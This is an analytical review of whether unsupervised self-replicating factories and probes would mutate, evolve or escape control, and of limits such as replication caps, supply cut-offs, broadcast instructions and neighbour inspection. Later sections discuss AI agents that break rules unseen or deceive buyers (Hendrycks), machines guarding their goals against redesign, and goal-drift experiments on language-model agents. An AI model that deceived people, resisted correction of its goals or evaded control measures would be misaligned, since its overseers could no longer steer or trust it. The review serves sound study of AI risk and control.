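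Ellery and Eiben consider this kind of repetition inefficient and prefer codes that add fewer check symbols. One code that is standard on spacecraft adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 faulty symbols in each block. Engineers can reduce the error rate as far as they like by putting one code inside another. The error rate falls exponentially while the resources needed grow only linearly.

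Wiley also compares the replicators with computer memory and the human body. Computer memory loses its charge so quickly that the computer must rewrite every bit thousands of times a second, yet uncorrected errors are rare. The human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of copies needed for the galaxy, and many people never get cancer. Wiley infers that the risk of a runaway mutant in the whole galaxy should be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer, even before engineers improve on biology.

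The comparison with cells is weak. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, object that a probe is likely to contain many cell-like components, as well as complex software. If a probe had 100,000 such components, and each was as likely to go wrong as a dividing cell, Wiley's advantage would disappear. They still agree that mutation is too weak a reason to assume that no civilization would build probes. Their simulation cannot show how often mutants would arise, because it assumes that every copy is perfect.

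### What the checksum leaves out

The figure of 10⁻⁷⁷ applies only if the checker works. The checker is a program running on hardware that the factory made, and its failure is far more likely than an accidental match. Suppose one checker in a million accepts every copy. The chance that a copy is both corrupted and accepted is then 1 percent of one in a million, or 10⁻⁸. If the Moon filled with the 3 billion factories that the NASA team calculated, about 30 corrupted descriptions would be accepted. A second checker in the new factory would reduce the expected number to 0.00003, but only if the two checkers failed independently, and a flaw in their shared design could disable both.

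Radiation can also flip a bit after the copy has passed its check, so the factory would have to repeat the check throughout its life. If the damage fell in the checking program itself, the factory might fail to detect errors in its own description and pass the broken checker on. Its descendants would then accumulate errors at the unprotected rate, one every 100 generations in the example above.

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) reports that cells with certain broken repair genes mutate 100 to 1,000 times faster than normal cells. Selection among cancer cells can favour those that have lost their repair systems. A lineage of factories with a broken error checker would likewise vary more than the others, although most of its variants would probably fail.

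Freitas and Merkle explain that living things often survive small changes because their ancestors survived many of them. Human engineers reach a design by reasoning, in large jumps, so a random change to it is unlikely to produce another design that works. This protection would be weaker if the makers had used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs through repeated variation and selection, because the finished factory would also be the product of many small changes.

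In computer models, some self-copying systems can evolve and others cannot. *Self-Replicating Strands that Self-Assemble into User-Specified Meshes* (Ewaschuk and Turney, 2005) discusses self-replicating loops, which are patterns on a grid much simpler than von Neumann's machine. If a user alters a loop, it will probably stop copying or repair itself, but some loops have evolved. Ellery and Eiben cite experiments with Avida, a system of self-copying computer programs, in which a program can copy itself but cannot evolve if every possible mutation stops the copying. They suggest that engineers might deliberately design factories this way. Neither model contains anything like a factory with millions of parts, so they do not show how often a mutant factory would work.

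Ellery and Eiben nevertheless conclude that some divergence in a growing population appears inevitable. One reading they offer is that error correction slows evolution without halting it. This fits the calculations better than Tipler and Wiley's stronger claim that no mutant need ever survive. Good engineering could make inherited description errors extremely rare as long as the checkers worked, but nobody can say how long they would work in a factory without outside maintenance.

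### Hardware that gets worse while the description stays the same

A checksum can detect errors in a machine's description but not a badly made gear. Ordinary wear is a limited problem. Freitas and Merkle expect any replicator to wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies, but its line continues if it builds enough sound copies first. The danger is greater if inaccurate machines build even less accurate ones.

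Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that copying errors would build up over generations and stop self-replicating probes from spreading across the galaxy. Kowald, who works on ageing, takes the idea from cell biology. Cells make proteins with ribosomes, which themselves contain proteins, so a ribosome that makes mistakes may help build a worse one. In mathematical models from the 1970s, if accuracy falls below a critical threshold, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Living cells normally stay above this threshold, where the error rate settles at a stable level.

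A simplified calculation shows how both outcomes can arise. Let e be the average error in a factory's parts, a the share of that error which reappears in the parts it makes, and b the new error added in each generation. The next factory then has an error of a × e + b. If a is 0.5 and b is 1 percent, a perfect first factory has descendants with errors of 1, 1.5, 1.75 percent and so on, levelling off at 2 percent. If a is 1 and b is still 1 percent, the error rises by one percentage point in every generation until the machines stop working.

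Kowald's own model covers only the case of decline. It describes how well a probe of generation n works by

S(n) = q^n

where q is the share of function that each generation keeps. Worse probes also take longer to copy themselves. The copying time is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where k sets the overall speed and S_d is the level of function at which copying stops. Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5 percent of its function (q = 0.95), that copying stops at 10 percent (S_d = 0.1), and that the first copy takes 500 years (k = 425). With these values, the 20th copy takes about 1,640 years and the 40th about 14,900. The line breaks down after 45 generations.

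Kowald converts generations into distance by assuming that stars are 5 light-years apart and that probes travel at 1 percent of the speed of light. The probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. They never reach 225 light-years, which would have taken 45,000 years with perfect copying. Kowald writes that the expansion slows and stops "without a single bit being changed" in the computers.

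The result depends heavily on the 5 percent loss, which is an assumption. With a loss of 1 percent, the line would last about 230 generations, and with 0.1 percent, about 2,300. Even at 5 percent, the factories would complete the 31 or 32 doublings needed to fill the Moon, although those of the 32nd generation would copy themselves about nine times more slowly than the first.

Kowald accepts that a probe could be accurate enough to avoid decline, but doubts that anyone would build one. High accuracy takes time, because the factory has to inspect and reject more parts and build the machines that do the inspecting. The makers would have limited resources and, by Kowald's upper guess, live a few thousand years, while even perfectly copied probes would take 40,000 years to reach stars 200 light-years away. The makers would therefore choose a faster, less accurate design that fails only after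 the generations they care about.

This argument applies even better to a lunar factory, because makers who need only about 13 doublings to reach a million tons have no reason to design for accuracy in the hundredth generation. But Kowald supports the trade-off with only a sketched curve, not engineering data, so a design good enough for 13 doublings may already be accurate enough for errors to settle at a stable level.

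Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, rejects the catastrophe, arguing that error-correcting codes and a built-in limit on copying would keep the description intact, while precise measurement and calibration would keep manufacturing accurate. The codes do not answer Kowald, whose machines decline even with a perfect description. Calibration does, because it can stop errors from passing between generations. Errors add up if a factory makes each ruler by copying the last one, but if it checks every ruler against the wavelength of light from a particular element, each generation starts from the same standard. In the simplified calculation, this makes *a* smaller.

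Human industry supports Ellery here, since machine tools have built other machine tools for more than two centuries and have become more accurate. But people did much of the measuring and redesigning, and Ellery offers no model of a factory that does this alone. The factory would also have to make its own precision measuring instruments. These are among the "vitamins" that the makers might send from Earth, and a factory that relied on them would lose its calibration some time after deliveries stopped.

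### Whether a declining lineage can evolve

In Kowald's model, every lineage eventually dies out. Function depends only on the generation number, so all probes of the same generation work equally well and selection has no differences to act on. Real factories would vary. One line might lose 4 percent of its function in each generation while another lost 5. The first would last 56 generations instead of 44 and copy itself faster throughout. If its descendants inherited the better accuracy, they would gradually replace the other line. Selection could then slow the decline, or stop it if some line were accurate enough to reach a stable error level.

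That requires hardware to pass on differences without any change in the description. Freitas and Merkle cite Chris Phoenix, who has written on nanotechnology and observes that a faulty robot arm might tend to build arms with the same fault. They also cite the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. In his example, a lever with a defect still works, but every lever made with its help has the same defect.

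These faults could meet the conditions for selection, but they probably offer little variety. Most defects in an arm would make its products worse without passing on the same defect. Evolution over a long period needs many different variants that can all reproduce. Freitas and Merkle contrast dogs, which breeders have developed into a vast number of forms, with the formose reaction, which forms sugars and speeds itself up but has no inherited variants. Hardware faults seem closer to the formose reaction. They may contribute to evolution mainly by disabling the checker, which would let description errors accumulate.

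### Deliberate redesign

Error correction prevents accidental evolution, but it does not stop machines from deliberately changing their own design. A program that rewrites the design description can also calculate the matching checksum, unless approval depends on a secret that only the makers hold. The factory then copies the new version as accurately as it copied the old one, which makes the change more likely to last.

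Redesign also avoids relying on random changes, which rarely work. A designer can alter a drill, its mounting and its assembly instructions together, then test a prototype before building a factory around it. One factory can also send its new plans to others by radio, so the change can spread within a generation. Freitas and Merkle advise against letting different kinds of replicator exchange such information.

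For its copies to change over generations, a machine would need to be able to inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs, according to Ellery (2022) in *Self replicating probes in SETI*. Ellery considers these abilities fairly easy to restrict, for instance by storing the control system in memory that the machine can read but not change. Yet Ellery also holds that a probe must adapt to unfamiliar star systems, and that this implies an ability to learn or evolve.

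Ellery and Eiben find this conflict even in a simple lunar machine. They want to fix the connections in its artificial neural networks so that it cannot learn, but printed circuits vary slightly, so someone or something has to adjust them. They doubt that makers could allow learning or evolution and still keep full control, and they consider partial control more dangerous than none because it gives an illusion of safety. The same conflict would arise when an abandoned factory used up the ore it was designed for. The factory would stop unless it could change its methods, which would mean it already had some ability to redesign itself.

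Wiley treats intelligence as a further safeguard. An advanced probe, in his view, would be at least as intelligent as a person and would notice if its offspring were dangerously abnormal. He argues that if a runaway mutation is unimaginable among wise human explorers, it should be equally unimaginable among such probes. This may be a fair answer to accidental damage but is a poor one to redesign, since human settlers have often abandoned the aims of the governments that sent them, without any mutation and for reasons they considered good.

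Present AI systems can do some of this work on software. Zhang and colleagues review programs that revise their own instructions, tools and code, and find that most soon stop improving. Without outside feedback, the programs often fail to correct their errors and may get worse, so even the most sophisticated systems in the review depend on external tests and human-written criteria. AI models can also decline in a similar way to Kowald's probes. When each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones, their output becomes less varied, an effect known as model collapse.

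Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can determine in advance, for every possible change to a program, whether the change will improve it. A self-redesigning factory would therefore have to rely partly on trial and error. Unlike a program that judges its own answers, it would have a clear outside test, because a new design either produces a working factory or does not. At NASA's assumed rate, each full trial would take a year, and finding out whether the copy could reproduce would take another. Simulations and tests of single parts could speed this up. But the test would measure only whether the design could copy itself, so a factory that no longer made anything for Earth could pass.

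## What selection would favour among unsupervised machines

The simplest trait that selection could favour is copying without doing anything else. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the full report of the 1980 summer study, covers this trait first in its account of machine social behaviour. In a few pages on the "sociobiology of machines", the team imagines a large population of machines that runs itself for long periods, and works out which inherited behaviours would spread.

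The team suspected that evolutionary explanations of behaviour might suit machines better than animals. Critics of these explanations ask which genes make an animal selfish or distrustful of strangers, and biologists can't easily answer. A machine's behaviour comes from its program, which can change and pass to its copies. The machines would also vary early on, because a factory in new surroundings might need more miners and fewer builders than its parent. The team offered no equations or simulations, so it could argue which traits could spread but not how fast.

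### Five behaviours in NASA's account

Like Anderson's rafts, machines that neglect their work will leave more descendants, if those descendants inherit the neglect and the saved effort goes into making more copies. Suppose ordinary factories spend a fifth of their effort on solar cells for Earth and double in number every 15 months, while a mutant makes no solar cells and doubles every year. If one factory in a thousand is a mutant, its descendants become the majority after about 50 years. But at these rates, 1,000 factories would grow to the 3 billion that the Moon could hold in about 27 years, when only 4 percent would be mutants. After that, mutants could spread only by taking over the sites of factories that wore out. Most of the selection would therefore happen in an old, crowded population, long after the makers' boom was over.

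Machines would also come to favour their own kind. Any self-running system has to notice machines that disrupt it, and NASA's team suggests a prudent rule. A machine should repair and supply others whose structure resembles its own, and dismantle those that differ greatly, even a badly damaged one that it built itself. This rule could arise without a programmer. If one machine happens to help its like and ignore the rest, the help goes to machines that carry the same trait, and the trait spreads. The team cites the biologist William Hamilton, whose condition for this is

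r × b > c

where c is the cost to the giver, b the benefit to the receiver, and r how closely the two are related. For human siblings r is one half. For exact copies it is 1, so help spreads whenever it is worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver. Within a lineage, dismantling the odd ones out slows further change. Between two lineages that have already grown apart, the same rule turns each into scrap for the other.

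Where machines may dismantle strangers, close inspection is risky, so the population would come to rely on outward signs of kinship, such as a radio code. A stranger that fakes the sign can obtain repairs, materials and energy, or get close enough to take the other machine apart. The false sign spreads if producing it brings in more resources than it uses and if the program for it passes to the copies. An appendix to the report describes a simpler form of cheating. Mobile robots called factons run a self-copying machine shop, and one with a faulty program could act like a virus, entering a shop and using its machines to build only more factons like itself.

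Machines that detect cheats keep the resources that their more trusting relatives give away, so detection spreads when cheats are common enough. If helping a cheat wastes ten days of output and checking a sign takes half a day, checking is worthwhile when more than one sign in twenty is false. As checking spreads, cheats become rarer, until machines that skip the check do better again. A population could therefore keep some cheats and some checkers indefinitely.

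Finally, unrelated machines might take turns helping each other. Following the biologist Robert Trivers, the team lists three conditions: the machines live long, stay in contact, and sometimes depend on one another. The help must also take little effort to give and be valuable to receive, like holding out a branch to someone who is drowning. If a repair takes the giver two days and a return favour would save it ten, helping benefits the giver on average when the chance of a return is better than 20 percent. Factories that stand side by side for decades could meet these conditions, but probes that leave for different stars could not. The machines would also need to remember which others had helped them and estimate which were likely to return a favour.

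The team notes that some evolutionary biologists credit this sort of bookkeeping with the rapid growth of the human brain. If that disputed idea is right, machines that began by trading repairs could become able to keep track of how others behave. The team wonders whether people should then "quietly emancipate them".

### Moravec's abandoned company

*Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 article in *Wired*, describes how the roboticist Hans Moravec thought a population of self-replicating machines might lose its supervisors. Moravec expected that by about 2040 robots would run entire companies, programmed to obey the law, pay taxes and compete. The search for cheap energy and materials would take some of their work to the asteroid belt, where no one regulates pollution or safety. A small seed colony could build everything it needed there, including copies of itself, and people would control it through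 the parent company. But if the company failed and left its research division in space, the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

This route to the scenario is faster than most. Anderson's rafts stopped serving people only after radiation damaged them. Their owners had already given Moravec's robots a drive to compete, so bankruptcy only has to remove the restraints.

Moravec thought that the robots would turn all the nearby material into machines and use all the available sunlight, but that they would rarely go to war, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". This makes sense for evenly matched opponents. If two 100-ton factories fight until one is wrecked and the other has lost 60 tons of machinery, an undamaged neighbour can take the material from both. The argument doesn't hold when the attacker is so much stronger that it loses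 almost nothing. Moravec also expected competition to reward intelligence above all, with the robots shrinking their bodies to save material for better brains. He may be right, but the swarm of simple machines in Lem's *The Invincible* also saves material.

### Machines that feed on other machines

A machine could gain a lot of usable material from a one-sided attack on another. A factory built to the NASA study's lunar design has to dig 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of new machine, while another factory already consists of refined metal and finished parts. In 2005 the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutated probes might therefore prey on the rest. They offered this as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilizations or their probes in such an old galaxy.

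Wiley objects that the predators could not catch their prey, because the original probes spread outwards in all directions at top speed and stop only to copy themselves, which predators must also do. A predator that copied itself less often might overtake the probes ahead of it, but only in one direction. This objection is strong while the probes still have empty space ahead of them. It is much weaker once probes have filled the galaxy, and it hardly applies to factories on the Moon.

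Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Let R be the number of explorers at a star and P the number of predators, both in thousands. Leaving out travel between stars, the equations are

dR/dt = b × R × (1 − R/K) − d × R × P

dP/dt = f × R × P − m × P

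The explorers multiply at rate b until they approach K, the most the star's resources can support, and lose members whenever predators find them. The predators multiply by eating explorers and die at rate m. In the main run, b is 0.6, K is 20, d is 1.33, and f and m are both 1, with time in millions of years. The simulation joins 500 stars into a network, and a small share of each population travels along each link.

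Both populations rise and fall at first, in a cycle of about 9 million years, and then settle. By the second equation, the predator population stops changing when R equals m/f, which is 1, so each star keeps about 1,000 explorers and about 430 predators. Without predators, each star would hold 20,000 explorers. Across the 500 stars, predation cuts the number of explorers from 10 million to roughly half a million.

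Forgan also varied the explorers' growth rate, the resources at each star and the rate of travel. The populations never stabilised in some runs, but large numbers of explorers survived in all of them, and Forgan concludes that predators would not hide the probes from view. This conclusion is more reliable than the figures, because nobody has data for choosing the constants. Predators that turned their prey into offspring a hundred times more efficiently would leave about ten explorers per star, few enough for chance to wipe them out at some stars.

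In Forgan's equations, a predator with nothing to hunt dies. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, find this unrealistic, because a mutated probe could still mine asteroids as its ancestors did. With x for the explorers and y for the predators, their equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The new term Ay is the predators' growth from raw materials alone, and Bx is the rate at which explorers mutate into predators. In the main example, α is 1, β is 0.5, γ is 0.2, δ is 0.1, A is 0.95 and B is 0.01. Both populations start at 300, in arbitrary units.

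The explorers die out. They decline whenever the number of predators, y, is above (α − B)/β, or about 2, and the predators start far above that level and keep growing whether or not they catch anything. Once the explorers are gone, the predators multiply at a rate of A − γ, or 0.75, compared with 1 for explorers that never mutate. The galaxy still fills with machines, but they are the mutants' descendants. This outcome requires only that A be greater than γ, so that predators can multiply without catching explorers, even if the mutation happens just once. Chen and colleagues expect new predators to replace the old ones again and again.

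The model does not include location, so its explorers cannot escape to a frontier, and Wiley's objection still applies to probes moving outwards. The newer model is the better guide to a crowded population in one place, because a factory that consumed its neighbours could also dig soil. Chen and colleagues assume that engineers would program probes to treat mutants as their own kind, and that predation begins when this recognition fails. It would begin much earlier under NASA's rule of dismantling any machine that looks too different.

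### What a moving frontier selects for

Machines that leave for other stars face different pressures from those that stay. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out what would happen if many independent colonists raced outwards for long enough. In the model that Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, sets out, a seed lands at an "oasis" such as a star, builds up resources there and launches more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, and all colonists have the same unchanging technology. The number of seeds from one colony that survive the next trip is

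G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony has to spend, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to arrive. Colonists at the front are those that advance at the highest average speed, counting the time they spend at each oasis, while keeping G at 1 or more.

Any surplus therefore goes into speed. Suppose a colony can afford 10,000 seeds. At a moderate speed, one in a hundred survives, and the colony has 100 successors. At a higher speed, only one in 10,000 survives, and the colony has a single successor, which is further ahead. After enough generations, the whole front descends from colonies that chose the higher speed. Tough seeds are also very valuable. Hanson calculates that a trillion plain seeds are worth no more than a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far.

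Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes the resulting way of life. Colonists at the front use almost all their resources for growth and travel, and they do not care what state they leave an oasis in. They seldom attack one another, because defending even a moderately developed oasis takes fewer resources than invading it. Moravec also expected little warfare, but Hanson gives a better argument for it, one that also makes predators that travel between stars less likely.

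Hanson makes the modest claim that there is at least a 5 percent chance that the whole package of assumptions will fit at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants in a million years. The model depends on many generations, and crossing 100,000 light-years in hops of 10 light-years takes 10,000 of them. *Space races*, a later study of fast settlement, points out that long-range colonization would involve few generations, so internal competition might lead to different strategies. Selection would have little opportunity to act if a civilization launched probes directly at distant targets.

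### The same argument about AI on Earth

Selection could also shape machines that never leave Earth. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armed forces compete and copy whatever works for their rivals. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, he concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building unselfish ones.

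Hendrycks illustrates this with two business agents, one instructed never to break the law and the other instructed not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will generally earn more, and other firms will adopt agents like it. Software generations could also take only minutes, so millions could pass in a human lifetime. Selfishness here means any trait that spreads AI systems at people's expense, and it requires no bad intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts a system as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AI that they understand less well.

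The traits that selection favours depend largely on who does the selecting. On Earth, people decide which systems to buy and copy, as they did with the machines in Butler's letter, so a system can gain by deceiving or manipulating them. Abandoned factories would have no customers, so any such tactics that helped them spread would be aimed at other machines, and the factories would be indifferent to people.

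The second premise is the weaker one, because selection also produces cooperation, as it has in ants. Hendrycks accepts this but argues that AI development does not meet the conditions for cooperation. Machines that are exact copies would meet Hamilton's condition better than any ant colony. Selection might well make them generous to their own lineage but ruthless to anyone outside it, including people.

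### Why capable machines might resist selection

All these arguments assume that the goals the machines pursue can drift away from those their makers intended. A capable machine would have a reason to prevent that. For example, a factory might have the goal of supplying Earth with solar cells and be able to predict how its copies will behave. If it discovered a redesign that doubled the rate of copying but dropped the solar cells, it would reject the redesign, because the new factories would not serve its present goal. For the same reason, it would inspect its copies, store its goals in several places, and repair or dismantle any machine that had begun to pursue something else.

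This argument applies to almost any goal, because a goal is less likely to be achieved if nothing is pursuing it later. It also fits machines better than animals because, as NASA's team points out, a machine's intelligence can read the program that built it, while an animal's brain has no direct access to its DNA. If all members of a lineage protected their goals in this way, their goals would differ too little for selection to have any effect.

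Machines that plan ahead would keep their goals even while competing to replicate. A factory whose eventual goal is to make solar cells can still spend the next thousand years copying itself as fast as possible, so that it has more factories later. Until then, selection would not favour a machine whose only goal is to copy itself over this one, because selection acts on behaviour and both behave the same way. Hanson accepts a version of this point, in which colonists stay competitive at the frontier for a long time while occasionally diverting a tiny share of resources, far behind it, to other purposes. Competition would act against them only weakly, and the settled regions would reflect whatever those colonists wanted.

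The argument that machines would protect their goals is convincing for machines that can both understand those goals and predict the effects of a redesign. NASA's seed factory could do neither. The lineage most likely to change its goals by mistake would be one that could redesign itself but not foresee the results. A machine whose goal had changed would have the same reason to defend the new goal as it had to defend the old one, so protection would also preserve the mistake.

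Experiments on present AI systems address a narrower question, whether an agent keeps the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave language-model agents a goal in their instructions, then exposed them to competing goals or had them temporarily pursue another goal as a means to an end. They measured how far each agent's choices departed from a neutral baseline. All the agents drifted more when the task required adapting over a long period and when their surroundings put pressure on them to depart from the goal, though some kept to it much better than others. The drift seems partly due to agents increasingly continuing patterns from earlier in the text they are working on. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), also concerns pressure from an agent's context.

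This drift happened within a single run. The agents had no offspring and the underlying models did not change, so selection had nothing to act on, and restarting the agents with their original instructions would remove the accumulated text. In a self-replicating factory, such a lapse would affect later generations only if the factory wrote its altered goal into the description it copied. Still, the experiments are evidence against assuming that a system will keep a goal merely because someone has stated it clearly.

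### One system instead of many competitors

Selection also requires competitors, and a single coordinated system could prevent them from appearing. An animal's cells mostly do not compete, because the body controls their growth and destroys many that escape control. A population of factories could work similarly, with each machine checking its neighbours and its copies against a common standard. The sound machines could stop a faulty one even if it was harmful and able to copy itself, as long as it was weaker than the thousands of them around it.

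In a mailing-list post, Hanson (2003) allowed only one exception to the long-run rule of evolution, "unified control over the universe". According to the 2008 essay, this would require a strong and stable government to keep all colonists close to one standard personality for a million years, and each colonist would have to work at preventing variation in its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self. If that succeeded, the standard personality would set the pace of colonization, and a population that preferred to spread slowly would do so.

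In this account, while the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after any colonists that break away. It loses that advantage when its growth slows. Once enough different colonists are travelling outwards fast enough, no threat or reward from the centre can reach them in time to influence them.

Distance therefore strongly affects how far selection would go. A radio signal can cross the Moon in a fraction of a second and the asteroid belt in about an hour, so factories there could report a deviant factory and act against it long before it finished its first copy. The nearest star is more than four light-years away. If a deviant factory there and its descendants each made one copy a year, their number would double four times before a warning reached us.

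## Ways to limit machines that copy themselves far from Earth

A lineage that stops copying early has few chances to evolve, so makers who need only a few thousand factories could build in a replication cap, a limit on how many times a machine or its lineage may copy itself. In 1980 NASA's team proposed a simple version in which the stored instructions contain a fixed number of generation commands. The factory crosses one off for each generation, and copying ends with the last. Other limits depend on something outside the individual machine, such as parts from Earth, a radio signal or a neighboring factory.

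### A counter that gets shorter

Ellery's cap on replication is modelled on the ageing of cells. Human cells in a laboratory dish divide about 50 times, then stop because their telomeres, the repetitive stretches of DNA at the ends of their chromosomes, have become too short. Telomeres lose 50 to 200 letters at each division because the cell cannot copy the very end of a chromosome.

Ellery would give the factory's memory a similar tail. The memory consists of small magnetic rings threaded on wires, as in the Apollo guidance computer, and each ring holds one bit. Before it makes a copy, the factory removes one blank ring from its own tail. It then builds a new memory with an equally short tail and copies the instructions into it. In an interview for Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Ellery explains that the tail codes for nothing, so the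 factory can lose a piece of it each generation without losing any instructions.

The parent's tail has to shrink along with the offspring's, or the parent could keep starting new lines forever. If the first factory's tail has three rings and each factory makes one offspring per round, one factory becomes two, then four, then eight, and none of the eight has any tail left.

Ellery prefers two offspring per round because the population then triples each time, reaching about 1.5 million in 13 rounds instead of the 20 or 21 needed with one offspring. For a galaxy, 24 rounds would give 282 billion machines. Ellery's figure of 424 billion adds all the rounds together, which counts surviving parents more than once. But both offspring must receive tails of the same length, so the factory needs another counter to stop it after the second. If that counter sticks, the factory can keep building copies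 without removing any more rings, a failure Ellery compares to cancer.

The design requires bulky memory. Ring memory of the 1960s held about a million bits per cubic metre, and a version with the program woven permanently into the wiring held 2.5 million. At the higher density, the 272 billion bits of NASA's seed factory would fill about 109,000 cubic metres, or more than 40 Olympic swimming pools. Ellery's factory would need a far shorter description or a denser memory.

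The cap also prevents the factories from replacing themselves when they wear out. The makers might want a command that lengthens the tail again, but it would be a weak point similar to the one that lets cancers escape their limit. An enzyme called telomerase rebuilds telomeres in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, and 85 to 90 percent of human tumours have switched it on. Most other tumours lengthen their telomeres by copying DNA from one to another, and some tumours change to this method when doctors block the enzyme.

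### A cap that fails once in a million copies

The cap on generations works only if the counter loses one ring each time a factory copies itself. Suppose the cap fails in one copy in a million, a rate chosen only for illustration because nobody has built such a counter, and that later copies inherit the fault. A factory that fails to remove a ring once adds only one generation. The more dangerous fault permanently stops the removal of rings, so that the factory's descendants can keep copying themselves without ever reaching the cap.

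| Cap, in doublings | Copies made | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 14 | 16,383 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1.05 | 65% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | about 1,070 | practically certain |

A 100-ton seed can grow into more than a million tons of factory in 14 doublings, so its makers could meet the 1979 workshop's target at fairly low risk. Sending more seeds with lower limits on doubling would not reduce the risk, because 16 seeds limited to 10 doublings make about as many copies as one seed limited to 14.

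After 30 doublings, the population contains on average about 16,000 machines without a working cap, because early failures have had time to multiply. Until then these machines have no advantage, since capped factories double just as fast. Then a billion capped factories stop copying while the 16,000 continue, and selection can hardly favor the uncapped machines more strongly. If they have room, they equal the capped factories in number after another 16 doublings. If factories already fill the Moon, they take over more slowly, moving into sites left empty as capped factories wear out without offspring to replace them.

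Ellery and Eiben suggest protecting the cap with a majority vote, which can also protect the stored description. With three independent counters, the expected number of failures at 30 doublings would fall from about 1,000 to 0.003, although a shared design flaw could still disable all three. The checks that reject faulty copies of the description must also exempt the tail, since its length is supposed to change.

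### Parts that come only from Earth

The makers can also let the machines copy freely but withhold something that every copy needs. The Moon has little copper, sodium or chlorine, according to *Lunar Demandite* (2022), which examines how to build a spacecraft from lunar resources. In Ellery and Eiben's design, the factories need salt from Earth to make motor magnets, to make silicone plastics and oils, and to renew the chemical bath that extracts metals. If the salt shipments stop, the factories cannot build more motors. The makers could similarly cut off tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which would all come from a central mine near the Moon's south pole.

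Both switches give up some of the benefit of self-replication. As the factories multiply, the supply hubs become bottlenecks. Ellery and Eiben also consider having one central plant build every machine, but they reject this as impractical. Such a plant would give its operators the most control but would end exponential growth.

Stockpiles would delay the effect of cutting off salt deliveries from Earth. If 1,000 factories had enough salt for 3,000 copies, their number could still double twice after the last delivery. Recycling is a bigger problem. A lunar factory should recycle its salt because every kilogram from Earth is expensive, but salt recovered from worn-out machines can also go into new ones. The population then stops growing, but new machines keep replacing old ones, so copying errors and selection continue. Selection would favour factories that took salt from their neighbours or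 found a process that did not need it.

Ellery and Eiben point out that the salt limit would not work on Mars, and Ellery concludes that neither supply limit would work for probes sent to other stars. A mine near the lunar south pole can limit copying only while somebody is able to close it, because its machines could keep delivering metal after their makers had gone.

### Instructions from outside

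A self-replicating machine can be designed to store no description of itself, so that it has no description that could be damaged or passed on to its copies. In one such design, which Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, a transmitter sends construction steps one at a time to a machine with no memory or computer of its own. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had a similar idea in 1967. He wanted to keep information and control outside the replicator, according to Taylor and Dorin's chapter *More Recent Developments*. Zuse admitted that people might question whether such a machine was replicating itself, but he thought this design would be the most useful in practice.

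Machines that need broadcast instructions to copy themselves stop copying when the broadcast ends, so this method works better than a stop command if the makers disappear. A stop command requires somebody to send it and the factory to receive it. NASA's team proposed one in the form of a radio signal that cuts a factory's main power line. This is possible because a factory generates its power centrally, unlike an animal, which releases energy in every cell.

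The time needed to transmit a machine's description depends on distance. At a million bits per second, a transmitter could send the 272 billion bits describing NASA's seed factory to every factory on the Moon in about three days. At 160 bits per second, the rate at which Voyager 1 normally returns data, the same description would take 54 years.

This limit fails if a machine records the instructions it receives. A machine is unlikely to gain a working memory and a player for it by accident, but a factory that builds computers for its makers already produces the parts. One machine could also record the instructions and transmit them to the rest, unless the machines could receive messages but not send them. Ellery and Eiben propose this restriction for a different purpose, to stop their machines from gaining extra computing power through one another.

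An outsider with a transmitter could take over the whole population of machines unless they accepted only instructions with a secret signature. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that self-replication is a poor guide to whether a machine could run out of control or be acquired by people who would misuse it. A factory that copies itself only while a transmitter guides it is safer than its ability to copy suggests, as long as its makers control the transmitter.

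### Inspection by neighbours

Under the rule that NASA's team described, a machine dismantles any neighbour that differs too much from itself. One advantage of using this rule as a deliberate safeguard is that it needs no help from Earth. *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982) describes a less destructive version, in which each field of factories has a common control system. This system stops the field's growth at the planned capacity and reprograms any factory that has a copying error. It also distributes the electricity, so it could presumably cut off power to a factory that did not respond.

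Inspectors would make mistakes, but the makers could probably tolerate them. If one factory in a million is deviant and inspectors wrongly condemn one sound factory in 10,000, they would dismantle about 100 sound factories for each deviant one. Those losses would be only 0.01 percent of the population, and the inspectors could reuse the parts. The loss of useful variety may matter more, because a factory that has adapted to unfamiliar ore also looks deviant.

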